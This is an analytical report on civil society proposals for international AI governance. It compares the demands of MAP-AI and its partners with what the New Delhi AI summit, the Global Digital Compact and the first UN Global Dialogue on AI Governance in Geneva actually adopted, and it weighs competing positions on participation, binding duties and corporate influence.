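The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) confirms two of the authors' specific complaints. It never mentions human rights, and it provides no way to check whether anyone keeps their promises. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsing governments only "take note" of most of the initiatives, such as a charter on wider access to AI and a platform for sharing successful uses. They call for multistakeholder engagement at the beginning and end but describe no procedure for it.

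The declaration also falls well short of what Kakkar and Shashank Mohan had requested in the Hindustan Times on 18 February. They wanted open multilingual datasets, protection for data labellers, specific mechanisms for hearing vulnerable communities, and a sustainability agenda for the Global South. The declaration supports energy-efficient AI and retraining for workers, but it does not mention languages, data labellers or how communities would be heard. The article appeared eight days after the near-final draft reached EU governments, so to act on it, even a sympathetic Indian minister would have had to reopen a text that dozens of countries were about to endorse.

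India went more plainly against their advice to avoid aligning with a geopolitical bloc when it signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration meant to counter China's dominance in critical minerals, on the sidelines of the summit. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, takes this as evidence that India was content with a place among the powerful and investment from companies it had previously criticised. Mishra accepts that India has to deal with many partners, but thinks it wasted an opportunity to build an alliance in the Global South.

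The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration was an achievement. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the United States are all on the list. The Global South was less fully represented than the total suggests. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list, and Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Pakistan are missing.

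In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), Research ICT Africa reaches a similar conclusion to Kakkar and her co-authors. It welcomes the broader group of signatories but calls the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It also notes that the New Delhi summit produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas the Paris summit had launched one on the environmental effects of AI, with 91 partners. The two assessments are not fully independent, because Research ICT Africa is a MAP-AI partner and its director was due to chair a workshop with Kakkar on 17 February.

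Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish assess the summit more favourably in a May 2026 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Writing for themselves and not for the Centre's member states, they argue that the summit put developing countries' concerns at the centre of the discussion and gave a very wide range of people a hearing. They cite the government's figure of more than half a million visitors. They also note that the charter, the platforms and the guiding principles built on the working groups' recommendations, so there was a route from consultation to outcome.

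At the summit, AI companies pledged to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Narayanan and Danish note that the companies are supposed to report progress through the existing Hiroshima AI Process. This partly answers the complaint about tracking, but the reporting is voluntary and covers only the companies, so the governments' declaration remains unmonitored. Like Kakkar and her co-authors, Narayanan and Danish want the next summit to take stock of earlier ones.

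### Influence through connections

The evidence most awkward for the March article comes from its authors' own organisations. The Global Network Initiative reports that its MAP-AI project contributed to two of the summit's expert groups and helped to shape outcomes, including the companies' pledge on multilingual AI. The pledge is a real result on a subject Kakkar has written about, though the Initiative has reason to describe its own project's influence generously. Kakkar and her colleagues were also hardly outsiders at the summit, since her event had official recognition and officials from several governments attended.

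Their success narrows the argument but does not refute it. GNI attributes the access partly to CCG's relationship with the Indian government and to nearly a year of contact with officials. A farmers' union in Malawi would have had neither. When influence depends on connections, organisations without them will be left out even if their knowledge is equally useful. Published procedures would help the farmers' union more than they would help CCG. The pledge also came from companies. There is no comparable sign that MAP-AI affected the declaration that governments endorsed, so the claim that civil society had little influence on official decisions still looks right in that case.

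### Would governments accept more rules?

One reason to leave the summits as they are is that their informality brings in governments that would refuse anything stricter, most obviously the United States. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who led the American delegation, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. He then told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This was settled policy, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists this rejection among the speech's main themes.

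Kratsios offered "sovereign" AI instead. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he urged other countries to build it on American technology. Kakkar and her co-authors object to this use of "sovereign" and warn that countries without real autonomy could end up renting large companies' models.

The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Softer wording may have won the endorsements, but the host, themes and diplomatic circumstances had also changed since Paris. Still, the United States seems very unlikely to have endorsed a text that included a monitoring body.

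This is a good argument against binding commitments and a fairly good one against a permanent secretariat, but it is much weaker against most of the ten points. A host can publish a calendar, pay for visas and explain what it did with written submissions without limiting any government's AI policy. Publishing a draft declaration is harder, since other governments may object to negotiating in the open, but a host could at least consult the public on the themes before drafting starts.

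If the texts have to stay voluntary, civil society groups may reasonably wonder whether they are worth the effort. The AI Now Institute raised this doubt before the summit, arguing that campaigns against the AI industry are strongest at national and local level, and that voluntary pledges can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. For a group with two staff members and a bill before its parliament, skipping the summit may well be the better choice. Kakkar and her co-authors do not discuss that trade-off. Their case is more persuasive for organisations that can work both at home and at summits, or whose governments tend to borrow their rules from abroad.

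### Geneva in 2027

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is set to host the summit in 2028. Hickok, Kakkar and their colleagues wrote in March that the UAE had also announced that it would co-host in 2027, but that this was unconfirmed.

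The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists two priorities: using AI for innovation and prosperity, and creating the conditions for its responsible use. These are broad enough that the summit could address or omit the Global Majority's concerns. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit and will help set its direction.

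Consultation for the Geneva 2027 AI summit has begun more than a year ahead. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026) describes an invitation-only roundtable in April 2026 and an open call for written submissions, whose results went to the Swiss government. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records contributors' frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Several wanted Switzerland to show "proof of implementation" through pilot projects and practical tools. MAP-AI planned its own session with Swiss officials at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. An early open call is the kind of procedure GNI and CCG recommend, but contributors will not know whether it mattered unless the Swiss government explains what it did with their submissions.

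## Proposals to the United Nations, from the Global Digital Compact to the Global Dialogue

Unlike the AI summits, the United Nations has a permanent secretariat. CCG sent proposals to the UN in April 2023, before governments had created the two UN bodies that now deal with AI governance. Kakkar helped draft another set in March 2026, less than four months before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

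### From advisers to a permanent forum

The Secretary-General formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity and did not have to endorse every point in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, a GPAI declaration and the Bletchley declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and no Western countries. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven, but one of the seven was a G7 ministers' statement that no other country could have joined.

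The advisory body made seven recommendations. A scientific panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, along with shorter papers on neglected public uses. Governments would discuss its findings twice a year with companies and civil society, and could voluntarily report serious AI incidents. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions, because standards bodies define words such as "fairness" and "safety" differently. The other four recommendations were a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

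Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, the same month as the report. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute that follows UN negotiations, the Compact and its parent agreement, the Pact for the Future, mandated both the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel assesses the evidence for the Dialogue to discuss. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. That is at most half as often as the advisers wanted.

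The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel presented a preliminary report there and warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### CCG's submission on the Compact

Kakkar and Swati Punia reviewed and edited CCG's *Inputs to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), which Punia wrote with Joanne D'Cunha, Tejaswita Kharel and Ananya Moncourt. *Inputs* proposes five principles: privacy, security, meaningful transparency, access for all, and informational self-determination, or people's control over information about themselves and how others use it. It applies them to data protection, AI and online platforms.

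Punia and colleagues want developers to consider privacy at every stage, starting with design, and to tell users what data a system collects. They also want regular audits, because AI can identify people even in datasets that no longer contain their names. Under security, they distinguish reliability, which is how well a system withstands unexpected conditions, from safety, which is whether it does its job without harming people or the environment. They say developers should check both throughout the system's life and could begin with NIST's voluntary framework.

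The authors accept that full transparency may be impossible, since developers do not always understand how their own systems reach an answer. They recommend explanations suited to different audiences, and "model cards", short documents that report how well a model works for different cultural and demographic groups.

They are more specific about human oversight. They recommend that an official review an AI decision about government benefits before it takes effect, and that a person be able to intervene in a self-driving vehicle in real time. In less sensitive cases, they say it may be enough for a person to review a decision when a user challenges it. This concentrates staff time where mistakes could do the most damage, but a welfare office that bought the system to save staff would lose much of the saving.

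The principle of access has no separate passage on AI, but the authors propose a right to refuse automated decisions. Under self-determination, they ask for diverse development teams and training data, monitoring of AI across cultures after its release, and a larger role for AI research from the Global Majority.

The Compact partly met these requests. It commits governments to uphold international human rights law throughout the life of an AI system, which is close to what CCG wanted. CCG had also asked for a common international baseline of data protection rights. The Compact led instead to the UN working group on data governance, so governments agreed on where to negotiate but postponed decisions on the rights themselves. CCG also wanted complaint systems that poor and rural people could use. The Compact provides for the UN human rights office to give advice on rights in the digital space,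 which may help a ministry write a better law but does not provide compensation. CCG was one of many contributors, and these similarities do not show that its submission changed the text.

### Common rules and local conditions

In 2023, Punia and colleagues called for "convergence in laws and regulations across jurisdictions" and for harmonised technical standards. The MAP-AI texts of 2026 contain more reservations about common models, which often come from the Global North. In a written submission to the Global Dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026) ask for mutual recognition between countries' rules instead of a "homogenization that disadvantages developing countries". The submission lists no drafters, so the difference does not show that Kakkar changed her mind.

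A set of minimum rights that each country applies in its own way would satisfy much of both positions. The 2023 authors asked only for "some level" of harmonisation in data protection, and warned that a complaint system confined to websites or big cities would exclude many people. Every country could, for example, guarantee the right to a human review when an algorithm refuses someone a welfare payment, with one government offering the review online and another through village offices in the local language.

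This solution works less well for technical standards. Mutual recognition usually means that one country accepts another's approval of a product without retesting it. If Kenya accepted a European certificate for a diagnostic system, it would save money but would treat the system like the toaster in Kakkar's comparison. CCG and GNI give a more modest example, in which one country may call a system "high-risk" and another may call it "sensitive". A shared vocabulary would let their regulators recognise that they have the same concern, without relying on each other's tests.

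Who writes the minimum standards also matters. The 2023 submission relied on an American framework for AI safety and on European examples for data protection. The UN has a better claim than the OECD to set common terms because it is a universal body, although its members may agree only on very general ones.

### The oral input of March 2026

Elonnai Hickok, Kakkar, Shashank Mohan and Jason Pielemeier drafted MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026). It is dated 18 March, the day after they published their criticism of the summits, and is addressed to the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

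The four drafters want the whole Dialogue to be based on human rights. They point out that the General Assembly's resolution already lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects, which gives it the authority to discuss what other AI forums leave out. Several of their procedural requests, such as a public record of submissions and their effect, repeat those in "From Delhi to Geneva".

Other requests are specific to the UN. Working groups of governments, companies, academics and civil society would prepare analysis for the co-chairs between the Geneva and New York meetings. Possible topics include public finance for AI, the protection of indigenous knowledge, and the harms that arise when people treat chatbots as human. A "Global Majority Track" would coordinate initiatives and bring problems to the Dialogue. The drafters do not explain who would belong to the track or how its conclusions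 would reach the main meeting. Without such a link, governments could send developing countries' concerns to the track and then ignore them. The drafters also ask for help with travel costs and visas for the New York meeting.

The drafters make two requests that would go beyond discussion. They want governments and companies to make firmer commitments, with a way to track them and hold each party to account, and they suggest a moratorium on uses of AI that violate international human rights frameworks. As worded, the moratorium would add little, because a government that violates its human rights obligations is already breaking the law. It would matter if governments agreed on which uses it covered. The Global South Alliance, another civil society coalition, asks for defined "red lines" of this kind in its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

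### What the written input added

MAP-AI's written submission followed in May. GNI circulated drafts to its 125 members, and its membership, which includes companies, endorsed the final version, as did partners in countries such as Nepal, Burundi, Ecuador and Indonesia. It has several new proposals:

- money for governments and civic groups in the Global Majority, including through the Global Fund on AI that the UN's advisers had recommended;
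- quotas for civil society and academic organisations, and time on the agenda for them to question governments directly;
- a citizens' track, with regional assemblies whose members reflect the local population;
- a published first draft of any formal outcome, so that people can comment on particular provisions;
- mandatory environmental reporting by AI companies;
- translation beyond the six UN languages, which 3 billion people do not speak.

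Publishing a first draft would probably do the most to address Kakkar's complaint that participation rarely affects outcomes, because people could compare the draft with the final text and see which comments led to changes. It would also cost little, whereas citizens' assemblies on several continents would be expensive, and the submission does not estimate their cost.

CCG and GNI also ask the Dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological risks and prioritize cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. They do not repeat the request for a moratorium. GNI's company members may have objected to it, but there is no evidence that they did, and they endorsed mandatory environmental reporting.

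### What the Geneva meeting adopted

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations at the meeting. Tammsaar gave lower figures the day after it ended: 2,200 participants and over 100 countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as the first AI forum where all 193 UN members sat at the same table. All of them could attend, but if the figure of 163 is right, about 30 did not. On that figure, more than 80 of the 118 countries that the advisory body had found outside every major initiative must still have sent someone.

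*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), sets out four areas of convergence identified by the co-chairs. AI is promising if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Closing gaps in computing power, data and skills requires investment and cooperation. Human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

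The table compares these points, and other accounts of the meeting, with the oral input's main requests.

| Asked for in March | Adopted | Not adopted, or still open |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights as the anchor | One of the meeting's four themes and an area of convergence | Civil society groups found the discussion uneven |
| Working groups between meetings | No official groups recorded | MAP-AI set up its own in September |
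| Public record of submissions and their effect | The UN invited written submissions | Participants did not know how the organisers had used them |
| Global Majority track | Regional dialogues, but no separate track recorded | Not an area of convergence |
| Travel and visa help for New York | Some funding for travel to Geneva | Civil society groups still wanted visa help in late July |
| Moratorium on uses that violate human rights | No agreement recorded | Not an area of convergence |
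| Tracking of commitments | No system recorded | Not an area of convergence |

Some participants may have supported requests that the areas of convergence omit, and a match between a request and those areas does not prove that the request had influence. The General Assembly had made human rights one of the Dialogue's subjects seven months before MAP-AI asked for it, and the co-chairs' call for "multistakeholder engagement" is too general to trace to any one submission.

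The best evidence on participation comes from a MAP-AI session in Geneva on 8 July, which both co-chairs attended. In the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, López calls outside involvement "essential" and acknowledges that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. Tammsaar acknowledges criticism that the meeting could not accommodate every member state. Several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and participants found some consultations "more monologue than dialogue". The participants had chosen to attend a meeting about inclusion, so they may have been more critical than the average delegate, but the co-chairs accepted part of their complaint.

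Participants also had mixed views of the Scientific Panel's report. They welcomed its resistance to the idea that AI's course is inevitable, but thought it put opportunities first and neglected risks specific to particular places.

MAP-AI has since begun some of the work it had asked the UN to organise. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (2026) announces three working groups, on safety, governance and infrastructure. They will meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027 and prepare proposals for New York and the Geneva AI summit. The groups are open to governments but have no official status, so the new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, can ignore their proposals.

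### Heavier duties for richer states

In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that works for people in the Global South, asks governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm. Under this principle, familiar from climate agreements, every country shares a duty but richer ones carry more of it. The Forum justifies this by arguing that the South has suffered most from the digital economy's extraction of resources, labour and knowledge.

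MAP-AI mostly asks for better procedures, funding and commitments based on existing human rights law. The Global Digital Justice Forum would replace voluntary safety pledges with binding standards, require risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems, and finance a network of public AI research centres. It also wants to change the trade, tax and intellectual property rules that it believes prevent poorer countries from developing AI on their own terms. MAP-AI borrows from climate policy too, taking its scientific panel and its mix of local, national and international action, but not its unequal duties.

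The Forum has the better explanation of why capacity is so uneven. A training programme will not help a country much if a trade agreement stops it from regulating the companies that sell to it. But differentiated duties are harder to define for AI than for the climate, where governments can compare emissions, and the Forum does not propose an equivalent measure. Computing power, company profits and past use of other countries' data would each produce a different ranking. Wealth would not be a reliable measure either, since China and the United Arab Emirates have far more AI capacity than many European countries. A scale based on current capacity might work, though it would place duties on India that its government may not want.

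The two coalitions compete for attention but also work together. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* lists CCG and the Forum among the organisers of a roundtable in New Delhi in February. After the Geneva meeting, MAP-AI, the Forum and three other coalitions published the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They call for binding accountability standards, a precautionary approach and bans or moratoria on specific uses, including biometric mass surveillance and systems that make chemical or biological attacks easier. Naming these uses fills the gap in MAP-AI's original moratorium. It also brings back a catastrophic risk, despite the written submission's proposal to make it less prominent. The joint text does not mention common but differentiated responsibilities. The report names no individual authors, so it is evidence of MAP-AI's position, not Kakkar's own.

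### The advantage of well-funded companies

Opening UN meetings to everyone may help those who already have the most influence. A large AI company can send lawyers and engineers to every consultation, while a small charity may have to choose between attending one and paying a month's salary. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry has an important role in policymaking but warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves at the public's expense.

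The American technology industry association CCIA (2026) asked for a multistakeholder Dialogue in which industry takes part "on equal footing with governments". MAP-AI's oral input also uses the phrase "equal footing", but for regional and sectoral groups. In Geneva, the American representative, Katy Strickland, called for industry to be a full partner, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also spoke.

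CCG and GNI acknowledge that companies and governments have a disproportionate voice. They propose bringing the groups together on fairer terms, through quotas, reserved speaking time and balanced working groups. The Global Digital Justice Forum would reserve at least half the time for participants from outside government. But it also wants separate consultations with civil society, because it fears that dissenting views will be "drowned out" in larger multistakeholder meetings. It asks for the final summary to record disagreements as well as agreements.

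The two approaches are compatible. In a joint session, officials can hear a data labeller challenge a company's account of its working conditions. A separate session gives smaller groups time to agree on what to ask for. Companies could still lobby ministers privately, but excluding them from the Dialogue would not prevent that, and it would remove one of the few places where others can question them in public.

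Quotas also don't reduce the difference in resources. MAP-AI's working groups, for example, depend on volunteers for nine months of meetings. A company can count those hours as part of an employee's job, while a small organisation has to take them from its other work. MAP-AI intends to balance the groups by region, gender and sector when it selects members, but paying participants from poorly funded organisations for their time would do more to keep them in the groups until June.
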